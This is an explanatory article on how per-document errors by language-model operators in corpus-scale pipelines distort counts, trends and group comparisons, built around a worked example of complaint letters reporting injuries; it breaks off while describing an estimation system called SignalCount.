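# Reliability and error propagation in corpus-scale analyses run through language-model operators

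## How language models answer questions about a large set of documents

Corpus-scale analysis with language models means applying one written instruction to every document in a large collection, the corpus, and then filtering, grouping, counting or summarizing the answers. A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes replies to written requests. One request and its reply make up a model call. Analysts use corpus-scale analysis when the facts they want are in free text rather than in a table. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes journalists at Berkeley who want to find patterns of misconduct in police records, many of which are hundreds of pages long. Companies ask similar questions about product reviews, support transcripts and system logs.

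Take a manufacturer that holds 100,000 complaint letters and wants to know how many of them report an injury from each of its products. Suppose that 2,000 letters truly do, though nobody at the company knows this. The work has four steps:

1. A filter selects the letters that report an injury.
2. An extraction step writes down the product that each selected letter is about.
3. A standardizing step replaces the various spellings and nicknames of a product with one name.
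4. A count gives the number of injury letters per product.

A sequence like this, where each step works on the previous step's output, is called a pipeline. The final table of counts is an aggregate, a result based on many documents.

### Why the model reads one letter at a time

A model's context window limits how much text a single call can hold. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. If each complaint letter fills one page, the corpus is about 40 million tokens, forty times Claude Fable 5.1's window. At that model's list price of $10 per million input tokens, reading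 all the letters once costs about $400, not counting the instruction sent with each letter.

The manufacturer could still split the letters into forty bundles of 2,500 and ask for a count in each, but the counts may be inaccurate. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which models did considerably worse as the input grew longer, and warn that a model may leave out some instances and add spurious ones. That evidence comes from models of 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. With any model, though, one answer per letter gives a table that a person can sort, count and compare with the letters, while a single total for each bundle leaves very little to check.

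An ordinary word search wouldn't work either. A search for "injury" or "injuries" would miss a letter saying that the handle came off and the writer spent the night in hospital, and it would wrongly count one that says "luckily there were no injuries." Each letter requires a small judgment about what it means, and the model makes all 100,000 of these judgments.

### Semantic operators

*Semantic Operators and Their Optimization* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2025) calls each such step a semantic operator. It transforms one or more sets of data according to a rule the user writes in ordinary language. The operators are named after the standard steps of a database query, where the rule is a formal condition such as "price above 100".

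| Operator | What it does | On the complaint letters | Model calls in a simple version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keeps the documents that meet a condition | Keep letters that report an injury | One per document |
| Map or extract | Writes a new value for each document | Name the product | One per document |
| Join | Pairs records from two tables that belong together | Match letters to catalogue entries | One per possible pair |
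| Group | Finds categories and puts each document in one | Sort the injuries into ten kinds | About two per document |
| Rank | Orders documents by a criterion | Put the gravest injuries first | One per comparison of two documents |
| Summarize | Writes one text from many documents | Describe how the injuries happen | One per batch, plus calls to merge |

*PROBE* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to run such queries, defines the filter formally. Applied to a table T, the filter returns the set {t ∈ T : y(t) = 1}, where y(t) is the label, 0 or 1, that the model gives to item t. Here, the filter returns the letters that the model labeled as injury reports. The paper does not assume that these labels are correct.

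With a catalogue of 500 products, a join that tests every letter against every product needs 50 million model calls, so engineers look for shortcuts. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns some joins into a classification task, in which the model is given each document once and picks the matching entries from a list. On one dataset this cut the running time from 4.4 hours to 3.8 minutes. A shortcut may also change which pairs the system finds, making the results more or less accurate.

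Grouping is the least obvious operator, since nobody has named the categories beforehand. In Patel and colleagues' method, the model first proposes a label for every document. A conventional clustering algorithm then sorts similar labels into the number of groups the user requested, and the model names each group after reading a few typical members. Finally, the model rereads each document and assigns it to a named group. For ranking, their method has the model compare two documents at a time. It picks one document as a pivot, compares all the others with it, and repeats this within the subset that could still affect the top few, until those are in order.

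### Summaries too large for one call

Unlike a filter, a summary needs all the documents together. Suppose the manufacturer asks what customers complain about most across all 100,000 letters. Liskowski and colleagues describe how Snowflake, a company that sells a cloud database, handles such a request. The system collects letters until a batch is full, and the model extracts the key information from that batch as notes. When the notes outgrow a batch, the model combines them into fewer notes, merging similar points and discarding what seems unnecessary. This repeats until a single set of notes remains, which the model uses to write the summary in a final call.

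If 100,000 letters are split into batches of 250, the model writes 400 sets of notes and then merges those, perhaps a hundred at a time. No single call includes the whole corpus. A defect mentioned in one letter per batch looks like a stray detail in each batch, so the notes may omit it every time, even though 400 customers complained of it.

Google's cloud database, BigQuery, works in much the same way. It divides the rows into batches, aggregates each batch, and then aggregates the results (Anchor and Williams, 2026, *Synthesize the big picture and analyze trends with BigQuery's AI.AGG function*).

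The alternative to merging in a tree is folding, in which the model keeps one running answer and updates it with each new batch. Patel and colleagues prefer the tree because earlier research found that it produced better summaries and because many calls can run at the same time. Shankar and colleagues chose folding because it preserves order, which matters when the pieces are sections of a textbook chapter, for example. They also let the model keep a scratchpad between batches. For instance, to list everyone who appears more than once in a set of documents, the model needs a record of the people who have appeared only once so far.

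Long single documents need similar treatment. Shankar and colleagues split a police file into chunks and attach some neighboring text to each one, so that a "he" or "she" can be matched to a name. They then run the instruction on every chunk and merge the answers.

### The systems

*SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such systems, traces the idea to databases of the early 2010s such as CrowdDB and Qurk, which passed plain-language instructions to paid human workers. Several later research systems used language models in place of the workers.

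LOTUS, the system of Patel and colleagues, adds semantic operators to pandas, a Python library for tables. When it uses a faster approximation, it provides a statistical guarantee that the result stays close to that of a slower reference method. Palimpzest lets users declare the transformations they want and determines how to run them. ThalamusDB applies plain-language conditions to text, images and audio, and stops calling the model once further rows cannot change the answer. DocETL, from Shankar and colleagues, is designed for long and complicated documents. It uses a model to break the user's pipeline into smaller steps and further model calls to check their output.

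The commercial versions are functions inside SQL, the standard language for database queries. BigQuery has AI.IF for filtering, AI.CLASSIFY for sorting into given categories, AI.SCORE for ranking and AI.AGG for summarizing. Google Cloud's *The AI.AGG function* recommends at most 20 million rows per query for AI.AGG. Snowflake offers AI_FILTER, AI_CLASSIFY and AI_EXTRACT, as well as two summarizing functions, AI_AGG and AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG, which became generally available in January 2026 according to Snowflake's *AI_AGG and AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG (General availability)* (2026).

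*Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) explains that users can combine these functions freely with ordinary SQL, so a conventional count can use a model's yes-or-no answers directly. *SEMA* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, structured much like the injury query, that counts the valid and positive reviews for each app in a store. The result is a column of whole numbers that looks the same as a count of rows in a sales ledger.

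### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

How good is the manufacturer's filter? Suppose it has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The letters then fall out like this:

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reports an injury | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Letter reports no injury | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,740 | 95,260 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents that truly match, here 2,000 of 100,000, or 2%. Recall, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of those documents that the filter accepts, 1,800 of 2,000. Specificity is the share of non-matching documents that the filter rejects, 95,060 of 98,000.

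Precision runs the other way. It starts from the accepted letters and asks what share of them truly match, which is 1,800 of 4,740, or 38%. With p for prevalence, r for recall and s for specificity,

precision = r·p / (r·p + (1 − s)·(1 − p)).

The filter's precision is only 38%, even though it handles 97% of ordinary letters correctly, because ordinary letters outnumber injury letters 49 to 1. The 3% of ordinary letters it wrongly accepts therefore outnumber the 90% of injury letters it correctly accepts. If 20% of the letters reported injuries, the same filter would reach a precision of 88%. The manufacturer sees only the bottom row of the table, which shows 4,740 accepted letters, more than twice the true number of injury letters.

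### Where error can enter

Besides the filter's mistakes, some errors arise before the model reads anything. The instruction may be vague. For example, "reports an injury" doesn't specify whether a rash, a near miss, or a hurt dog counts. Lao and colleagues note that each system also wraps the user's instruction in its own template, so the same instruction can reach the same model in different forms.

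Documents can fail to reach the model. Anchor and Williams warn that the AI.AGG function silently skips a whole row if even one of its several fields is empty. It may also skip a row that is too big for the context window.

The model call can also return a wrong answer or none. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, BigQuery's functions return an empty value for any row whose call fails. By default, the query still succeeds with a warning, whatever share of the rows failed. Because a SQL filter keeps only rows for which the condition is true, an injury letter whose call failed is left out of the count, just as if the model had rejected it.

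Merging names also introduces errors. Shankar and colleagues give the example of "New York City", "NYC" and "The Big Apple", which a database treats as three places until they are merged. In the complaint letters, leaving two spellings of one heater's name unmerged would split its injuries across two rows of the table, while merging the names of two different heaters would attribute one heater's injuries to the other.

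A database counts letters correctly, but this overcounts accidents when two letters describe the same one. The risk of a wrong count is greater when a summarizing function does the counting. One of Google Cloud's sample answers from AI.AGG ranks companies in a set of news articles and puts Microsoft first, "referenced 64 times". The model wrote that number as part of its text after merging batches, without running a counting operation.

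In the last step, a model call writes the summary from the merged notes, without access to the original letters, and it can easily change "several customers mention burns" to "burns are a common complaint".

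## What a correct result means

An accuracy figure for the manufacturer's filter means little until someone says what the filter's answers agreed with. There are four possible standards:

- the facts: the filter accepts a letter exactly when the letter reports an injury
- human labels: the filter gives the same answers as people who read the letters
- a reference model: the filter gives the same answers as a stronger or costlier model
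- the filter itself: a rerun gives the same answers again

The manufacturer cares about the facts. The other three are easier to measure, so analysts often use them as substitutes, but an answer can meet any one of the four standards and fail the rest. Suppose a cheap model answers "yes, this reports an injury" to each of these letters on its first run:

| Letter | Facts | Human label | Reference model | Rerun | The first "yes" agrees only with |
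|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a night in hospital in its last line | Yes | No | No | No | The facts |
| Describes a cracked lid and adds that nobody was hurt | No | Yes | No | No | The human label |
| Jokes that the price nearly killed the writer | No | No | Yes | No | The reference model |
| Describes a scorched tablecloth | No | No | No | Yes | The rerun |

Similar gaps appear in real systems. Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *SemReuse*, tested four fairly small open models on a set of 46 different filters. They repeated 200 calls per model and got the same answer every time. They had also written down 24 cases where one filter should imply another. For example, a document about medicine should also be about science. On Llama-3.1-8B only one of the 24 held without exception, and that was a word-for-word repeat of an earlier filter. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B,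 rejected as "science" 62–66% of the documents that they had accepted as "medicine". If medicine really is part of science, each of those documents has at least one wrong answer, which a rerun would simply repeat. (Some of the conflict may come from the wording, since a patient's question about back pain is about medicine but arguably not about science.)

Any two of these models agreed on 92–97% of documents, but they shared only 49–70% of the documents that at least one of them accepted. Both can be true when matches are rare. If two models each accept 80 of 1,000 documents and have 60 of these in common, they disagree on 40 documents. Their agreement is 96%, but they share only 60 of the 100 documents that at least one accepts. Choosing a different reference model would therefore change a good part of the "correct" answer.

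### What the accuracy guarantees cover

Several query systems advertise accuracy guarantees. Running the strongest model on every document is expensive, so these systems use a cheaper model, the proxy, for the easy documents and send the rest to the strongest model, which this literature calls the oracle. The guarantee limits how much using the proxy can change the result.

In LOTUS, Patel and colleagues define the correct behavior of each operator by a reference algorithm. For a filter, the reference algorithm asks the reference model about every document, one at a time. They note that this model may in practice be the strongest one the analyst has available. A faster method must reach an accuracy target γ, measured against the reference algorithm's output, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a filter it works like this:

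1. The proxy gives every document a score for how likely it is to match.
2. The system draws a sample, and the reference model labels it.
3. From the sample, the system works out two cut-off scores, one to meet a precision target and one to meet a recall target. Each may fail with probability δ/2.
4. The system accepts documents above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and asks the reference model about everything in between.

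Patel and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and δ to 0.2 by default, which allows one run in five to miss the target. The guarantee applies to each operator separately, not to a whole pipeline.

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, present a method called BARGAIN with a stronger guarantee of the same kind. For n documents, they define accuracy as

accuracy = (number of documents where ŷᵢ = O(xᵢ)) / n,

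where ŷᵢ is the system's answer for document xᵢ and O(xᵢ) is the oracle's. BARGAIN ensures that this accuracy is at least T with probability at least 1 − δ. In their experiments T was 0.9 and δ was 0.1, and for the tasks that used language models the oracle was GPT-4o. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula.

BARGAIN's advantage over LOTUS is that its statistical guarantee holds at any sample size. LOTUS builds on an older method, SUPG, whose guarantee strictly holds only as the sample grows without limit. To show the difference, Zeighami and colleagues relabeled blocks of 100 images in a dataset as matches, for instance the 100 with the lowest proxy scores. SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although it was set to miss at most 10% of the time. Recall is harder to guarantee when matches are rare. Zeighami and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of sampling methods,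 a strict recall guarantee forces low precision on such data. They therefore let users relax the guarantee, but the relaxed version can ignore matches in score ranges where matches are sparse.

Both systems work as promised on less difficult data. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) reports that LOTUS and BARGAIN each met a 95% accuracy target in 98 to 100 of 100 runs on both the PubMed and BigPatent corpora.

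### When the reference is wrong

Suppose the reference model is the filter described earlier, which accepts 4,740 letters, of which only 1,800 report an injury. A cheaper model that gives the same answer on every letter has perfect recall and precision by the definitions in LOTUS and BARGAIN, but its precision is only 38% when measured against what the letters actually report.

If the copy needs to reach only 90% recall relative to the reference, it can drop 474 of the 4,740 letters. The result improves if all 474 are false alarms, but if they are all real injury reports, the copy still meets its target while true recall falls from 90% to 66%.

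For yes-or-no answers, if the reference is right on a fraction a of documents and the copy matches it on a fraction g, the copy is right on a fraction between a + g − 1 and 1 − |a − g|. If both a and g are 0.9, the copy is right on between 80% and 100% of documents. The guarantee supplies g, but someone has to measure a separately by comparing the reference model's answers with the documents.

An accuracy target is especially weak when matches are rare. *PROBE* points out that a system can score high accuracy by rejecting everything. The manufacturer's reference model rejects 95,260 of 100,000 letters, so a copy that rejects every letter agrees with it 95.26% of the time. The copy would meet a 95% accuracy target while reporting no injuries. A recall target would catch this, because the copy's recall is zero.

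Published figures can make these standards hard to tell apart. Patel and colleagues report that, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, their optimized program reached 99.8% accuracy relative to the unoptimized one. This figure is the optimized program's accuracy against the dataset's labels (91.0%) divided by the unoptimized program's (91.2%), not the share of claims on which the two programs agreed. That share could be as low as about 82%, if their mistakes fell on entirely different claims.

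*PROBE* scores results against the benchmark's labels instead of treating the model's labels as the truth. It uses F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. Asking the model about every item gave an average F1 of 0.797, and PROBE's cheaper method gave 0.762. A cheaper method that reproduced the model's labels exactly would still have scored 0.797.

Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, treat the oracle as the truth and call this the standard convention in the field. This is reasonable for comparing the speed of several methods, since they all have the same target. But Kim and colleagues also fold any gap between the oracle and the truth into "irreducible noise", which they estimate from the oracle's own confidence. If the oracle gives a probability p to "yes", the noise on that document is the smaller of p and 1 − p.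 This estimate reflects the oracle's uncertainty, so it misses confident mistakes. If the oracle wrongly gives a 99% probability that the scorched tablecloth is an injury, the estimated noise on that document is only 1%.

### Conditions on which careful readers differ

So far, a fact has determined whether the filter was right. Now suppose the manufacturer asks which letters "complain about service", and one letter says that the parcel took three weeks to arrive. Two careful readers may disagree about whether delivery is part of service, even though neither has misread the letter.

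Suppose that 60 letters in a batch of 1,000 complain about staff and another 40 complain only about late delivery. The correct count is 60 on a narrow reading of the instruction and 100 on a broad one. If a model returns all 100 letters, a labeler who reads the instruction narrowly will find 40 mistakes, and one who reads it broadly will find none. A better model wouldn't help, because the instruction doesn't specify which reading is intended.

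*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when many of its items may have several correct ratings. Scoring a model against a single label per item then counts some legitimate differences of interpretation as errors. These differences are unlikely to be spread evenly across items. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) includes a guessing game in which a model answers questions about a hidden object. A person labeled 300 of the questions without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the person and the model was high, and they disagreed mostly about borderline categories and questions that only partly applied.

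Vague wording may also make results vary more between runs. In *Evaluating Variance and Reliability of LLM Powered Semantic Operators Under Ambiguous Queries*, Kumar ran LOTUS repeatedly on questions about films and compared its results with those of conventional database queries. Ambiguous questions gave more variable and less accurate results. Kumar gives almost no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

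### Telling an ambiguous question from a wrong answer

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) defines an interpretation as a reformulation precise enough to have an unambiguous answer, and says different interpretations should lead to meaningfully different answers. The manufacturer could write out the plausible readings of "complains about service" and answer each one from the letter. If the model's answer is right on one of these readings, the question was ambiguous; otherwise the model was wrong. It's best to write the readings before looking at the model's answers, because with enough ingenuity one can find a reading that excuses almost any mistake.

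Reasons also help to separate legitimate variation from error. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people label pairs of sentences and explain each label, then judge in a second round whether each explanation supported its label. *VariErr NLI* treats differing labels with valid reasons as legitimate variation and labels with invalid reasons as errors. GPT-4 was the best of the automatic methods tested for finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

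Even a clear question can lack a single correct answer if the document contradicts itself. For example, a letter might say that a blender blade cut the writer's son, then add in a postscript that he probably cut himself on a broken glass. The letter supports both "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the blender injured someone. The analyst could adopt a rule, such as using the latest statement, or allow the answer "unclear". A filter that must return yes or no hides the conflict. The analyst also has to decide whether the answer should reflect what the letter states or what actually happened, which the letter alone cannot establish.

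### When the gold standard is wrong

Reference labels, which evaluators often call a gold standard, can contain human mistakes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI ...* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on removing identifying details from 100 medical notes at a children's hospital in Texas. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 such details. The models removed another 414 identifying details that the annotators hadn't marked, and the scoring counted each one as a false alarm.

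The team then picked the ten notes where the models and the gold standard differed most. An expert reviewed 49 of the disputed instances, covering 22 terms such as hospital abbreviations and building names, and judged all 49 to be identifying details. Marking those terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes added 227 details to the original 1,531. Since the annotators' training had covered identifiers specific to the hospital, the omissions look like oversights rather than a different reading of the task.

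With a basic prompt, the best model's recall on the ten notes fell from 0.972 under the original labels to 0.847 under the corrected ones. It fell because the original labels had left out many of the details the model missed, not because the model's output got worse. The basic prompt had the best F1 under the original labels, but under the corrected ones it scored lower than a prompt that named the hospital's own kinds of identifiers and warned against removing too much.

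The study shows that a model can lose points for a correct answer, and that incomplete labels can make the worse prompt look better. It doesn't show how many errors the gold standard contains overall, because Palacios and colleagues chose the notes with the largest discrepancies and re-marked only the 22 terms. They found those terms through the models' own output, which favors the models, and any detail that both the annotators and the models overlooked is still missing. Statistical corrections for imperfect labels exist, but they require an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

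### What the analyst must write down first

*PublicAgent* (2025), a system for analyzing public data, checks a user's question for imprecise terms, an unclear period or place, and undefined thresholds. "How many adults have high blood pressure?" needs an age, a blood pressure reading, a country and a year. For a corpus of documents the list is longer. Before an error rate means anything, the manufacturer has to settle:

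1. what it is counting: letters, injured people or accidents
2. what qualifies as an injury, with rulings on borderline cases such as rashes and near misses
3. which products, dates and countries are included
4. whether the letter's own words decide the answer or outside evidence can overrule them
5. what happens to contradictory letters and to failed model calls
6. whose answers count as correct, and how labelers resolve disagreements

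If a reference model supplies the correct answers, the manufacturer must also fix that model's version, prompt and settings. Tran-Truong and colleagues assume a fixed answer for every pair of filter and document, because otherwise the set of matching documents wouldn't be well defined.

The vague instruction "reports an injury" might become: "The letter states that one of our products physically harmed a person, however slightly, in 2025 or later. Near misses and harm to animals do not count. If the letter contradicts itself, answer 'unclear'." If the manufacturer later decides to count near misses, it will need to relabel its test letters as well as change the prompt.

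## How errors on single documents distort counts and comparisons

Suppose the manufacturer has defined what counts as an injury, so every letter has a correct answer. Its filter classifies 96.9% of the 100,000 letters correctly but flags 4,740 as injury letters when only 2,000 are.

The filter misses 200 injury letters, which lowers the count, and accepts 2,940 ordinary letters, which raises it. Accuracy depends on the sum of these mistakes, 3,140 wrong answers out of 100,000. The error in the count is the difference between them, 2,740, which is larger than the true count of 2,000.

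### The expected count

Let p, r and s again be the prevalence, recall and specificity. The filter accepts a share r of the matching documents and a share 1 − s of the others, so the share of the corpus that it accepts is, on average,

q = r·p + (1 − s)·(1 − p).

For the complaint letters this is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0474, or 4,740 letters. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this formula the classical misclassification relationship. Solving it for p gives a corrected count, provided someone has measured r and s on hand-checked letters.

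The same filter can overcount or undercount, depending on how many of the 100,000 letters report an injury:

| True injury letters | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Reported count | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 2,997 | 3,087 | +2,987% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,940 | 4,740 | +137% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,700 | 11,700 | +17% |
| 23,077 | 20,769 | 2,308 | 23,077 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,500 | 46,500 | −7% |
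| 80,000 | 72,000 | 600 | 72,600 | −9% |

The filter misses 10% of injury letters, so its count can be at most 10% too low. There is no limit on the percentage by which the count can be too high, because the filter would flag 3,000 letters even if none were injury letters.

When the thing being counted is rare, false alarms matter far more than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a model that wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand will produce about as many false alarms as real detections. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a minimum.

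Improving recall alone can make a count less accurate. If the manufacturer's filter caught every injury letter but still accepted as many ordinary letters as before, the count would be 4,940. Keeping recall at 90% but cutting false alarms from 3% of ordinary letters to 0.3% would lower the count to 2,094.

### When the errors cancel

The count is right on average when misses and false alarms are equally numerous. This happens at a prevalence of

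p* = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − r)),

which is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%, for the manufacturer's filter. Below that the filter overcounts, and above it the filter undercounts. Other error rates move the break-even point. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a model that grades answers, wrongly accepting 30% of incorrect ones and rejecting 10% of correct ones. It overrates any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any above.

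The count can be correct even when the list of accepted letters is wrong. At the break-even point, the filter's list contains 2,308 letters that report no injury and omits 2,308 that do. A company that wanted to contact injured customers would care about both kinds of error.

Conversely, a count can be wrong even when the agreement score is good. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes toward homelessness, warns that scores such as F1 can hide systematic overcounting or undercounting of a category. The manufacturer's filter has an F1 of 0.53. A second filter that accepted 2,000 letters, 1,068 of them real injury reports, would have the same F1 but a perfect count.

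Error rates that barely affect a count when matches are common can greatly inflate it when matches are rare. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) used a language model to find sentences in which the English verb "consider" expresses an evaluation. In a test of 1,454 lines, the model made 11 false alarms and 3 misses, so it counted 648 evaluative uses where there were 640, an overcount of about 1%. True matches made up 44% of those lines. If they had made up 2%, the same error rates would have produced an overcount of about 66%.

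Cancellation can also make a comparison look sound when the figures behind it are badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had larger models grade the reasoning of two small ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam-style questions with known answers. On law questions, the judge Mistral Large estimated their accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Both estimates were about 39 percentage points too high, but the estimated difference of 2.5 points almost matched the true difference of 2.6. Fiedler attributes this to coincidence. When Gemma 4 31B graded the same two models, its errors didn't cancel as well, and Gemma 3 came out 4 points behind instead of ahead.

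### Why a larger corpus doesn't help

If the filter's mistakes on different letters are independent, its count will usually fall within about 110 of 4,740. For a corpus ten times as large with the same prevalence, it will usually fall within about 340 of 47,400, so the random variation shrinks from 2.3% to 0.7% of the count. But the filter still overcounts by 137%, because the true number also grows tenfold, to 20,000.

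Random mistakes on a yes-or-no question generally don't average out. Mislabeling an ordinary letter raises the count and mislabeling an injury letter lowers it, but with 49 ordinary letters for every injury letter, there are many more chances to raise it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, such as variation in a model's output, from systematic error, such as repeatedly misclassifying certain topics. It warns that ignoring either can bias later estimates, even when accuracy and agreement are high.

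Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's daily figures in many policy areas fluctuate less because of sampling than because of label quality and changes in the mix of topics. When label quality is the limit, labeling more items doesn't make the figure more trustworthy, so Pinterest has to improve the prompt and have people check selected items instead.

### Changes over time

Perhaps the manufacturer cares less about the exact number of injury letters than about whether it is rising. If the error rates stay fixed, the bias might seem harmless, since it affects both years. Subtracting one year's expected share from the next gives

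q₂ − q₁ = (r + s − 1)·(p₂ − p₁).

The multiplier r + s − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.87 for this filter. If the true share of injury letters doubles from 2% to 4%, the reported share rises from 4.74% to 6.48%, an increase of 1.74 percentage points instead of 2. That is only slightly too small, but most people would read the change as a percentage of the earlier figure. They would see an increase of 37% instead of 100%, because each year's count includes nearly 3,000 false alarms.

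Improvements also look smaller. If a redesign ended all injuries, the reported count would fall from 4,740 to 3,000, and the manufacturer might conclude that the redesign had prevented about a third of injuries.

But error rates can change. If an updated model wrongly accepts 4% of ordinary letters instead of 3%, the count rises by 21%, to 5,720, even if the number of injuries stays the same. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep the model version fixed where they can and treat sudden rises as suspect. When an alert goes off, they label the same items again and send human experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

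The same model can also make more errors on some documents than on others. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify statements as showing solidarity with migrants, opposition to it, a mixture or neither, and compared the results with human labels on 2,184 passages. The models chose "neither" too often, especially for speeches from 1867 to 1900, where solidarity might be expressed through legal argument rather than open sympathy. Uncorrected labels would therefore tend to make early politicians look more indifferent than they were.

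The models reproduced the broad trends fairly well. Across the models and combinations of models tested, the correlation with the human trend by decade averaged between 0.76 and 0.91, but only 0.39 to 0.56 for finer categories. Human labelers found that compassionate solidarity, which appeals to people's suffering or need, was the dominant kind, but the models overcounted solidarity based on shared membership. One of the best models, gpt-oss-120B, put 32% of the compassionate passages in the membership category. The opposite mistake was much rarer, at 5–6%, so the errors mostly shifted passages from compassionate to membership and changed which category was largest.

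### Differences between groups

Comparisons between groups are riskier still, because the filter may make more mistakes on one group than on another. Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 letters about toasters and 10,000 about heaters, and 2% of each report an injury. The filter has a recall of 90% for both. It wrongly accepts 3% of the toaster letters that report no injury, but 6% of the heater letters that report none, because many of those mention burning smells. It will therefore count 474 injury letters for toasters and 768 for heaters, or 62% more, although the true number is 200 for each.

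Now suppose toasters are actually more dangerous, with injuries in 3% of their letters. The filter counts 561 toaster injuries, still fewer than the 768 for heaters. Heaters therefore wrongly appear more dangerous, and a larger corpus would only make this conclusion look more certain.

Fiedler found a reversal like this on biology questions. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma 3. But Gemma 3 was 12.7 points behind when Mistral Large graded the answers and 11.5 points behind when Gemma 4 31B did. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The main reason was a difference in recall. On a separate set of questions, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

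The German debates show how such a difference can arise from the text itself. Kostikova and colleagues found that two models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, too often labeled speakers from the Greens and the Left as opposing solidarity with migrants. Often, those speakers were describing an anti-migrant position to criticize it, and the models attributed the position to them. A party could look more hostile to migrants just because it often quotes its opponents.

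*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a proof that if the errors in a model's labels correlate with a variable in a regression, the estimates can stay wrong no matter how small the average error is or how much data the analyst collects. Such errors can also make significance tests misleading.

In other studies, the model assigns people to the groups being compared. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) used 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race to test three language models and several older tools that infer race from names. In this sample, the share registered as Democrats was 52.9 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Treating each tool's best guess as the voter's race understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. Each inferred group included people from other groups, which brought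 the groups' Democratic shares closer together.

Missing answers can also distort a comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only about half of the voters, though it was right on 89% of those. The voters without a label were disproportionately older Black voters, which is partly why its labels overstated the true 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool's labels removed the error due to missing voters but not the error due to wrong labels. The manufacturer faces the same problem if failed calls or answers of "unclear" are more common for one product than for another.

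### Rankings and totals

The manufacturer's final table lists injury letters by product, and its readers will probably look at the top rows first. Suppose a kettle has 1,000 letters, none of them about an injury, and a fan has 100 letters, 20 of them about injuries. With the original error rates, the filter flags about 30 letters for the kettle and 20 for the fan. The kettle ranks higher only because it has more letters that the filter can wrongly flag. Ranking by the share of each product's letters that are flagged puts the fan first, with about 20% against 3% for the kettle. If the error rates are the same for every product, ranking by share gives the right order on average, though products with few letters can still reach the top by chance.

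The effect of an error on a sum also depends on the size of the item. If the manufacturer adds up the compensation that injured customers demand, one wrongly accepted letter demanding $1 million can outweigh hundreds of correct ones. Similarly, Dobi and colleagues weight each item on Pinterest by its views, so a few widely seen items can dominate a day's estimate. Error rates measured on an unweighted test set may therefore be misleading. Counting distinct accidents rather than letters introduces further errors, because someone must decide which letters describe the same accident.

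### SignalCount, a system that estimates counts in seconds

How large are these biases in a working product? Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *SignalCount*, offer unusually detailed evidence from a commercial application with thousands of customer organizations. Its users filter their records by ordinary columns such as age, then add a condition in plain language. The full pipeline uses a fast classifier to score the records and sends those scoring at least 0.10 to a language model, the judge, for a final yes or no. On a large set this can take half an hour or more, so SignalCount estimates the result without calling the judge:

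1. The database counts exactly how many records pass the ordinary filters and draws a random sample of at most 1,000.
2. The classifier scores each sampled record.
3. A calibration table converts each score into the probability that the judge would accept the record. The table comes from past records for which the company has both a score and a verdict.
4. The system multiplies the average probability by the exact number of filtered records.

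For example, suppose 50,000 patients pass the filters. In a sample of 1,000 of them, 50 have a probability of 0.8 and the rest have a probability of zero. The average is 0.04, so the estimate is 4% of 50,000, or 2,000 patients.

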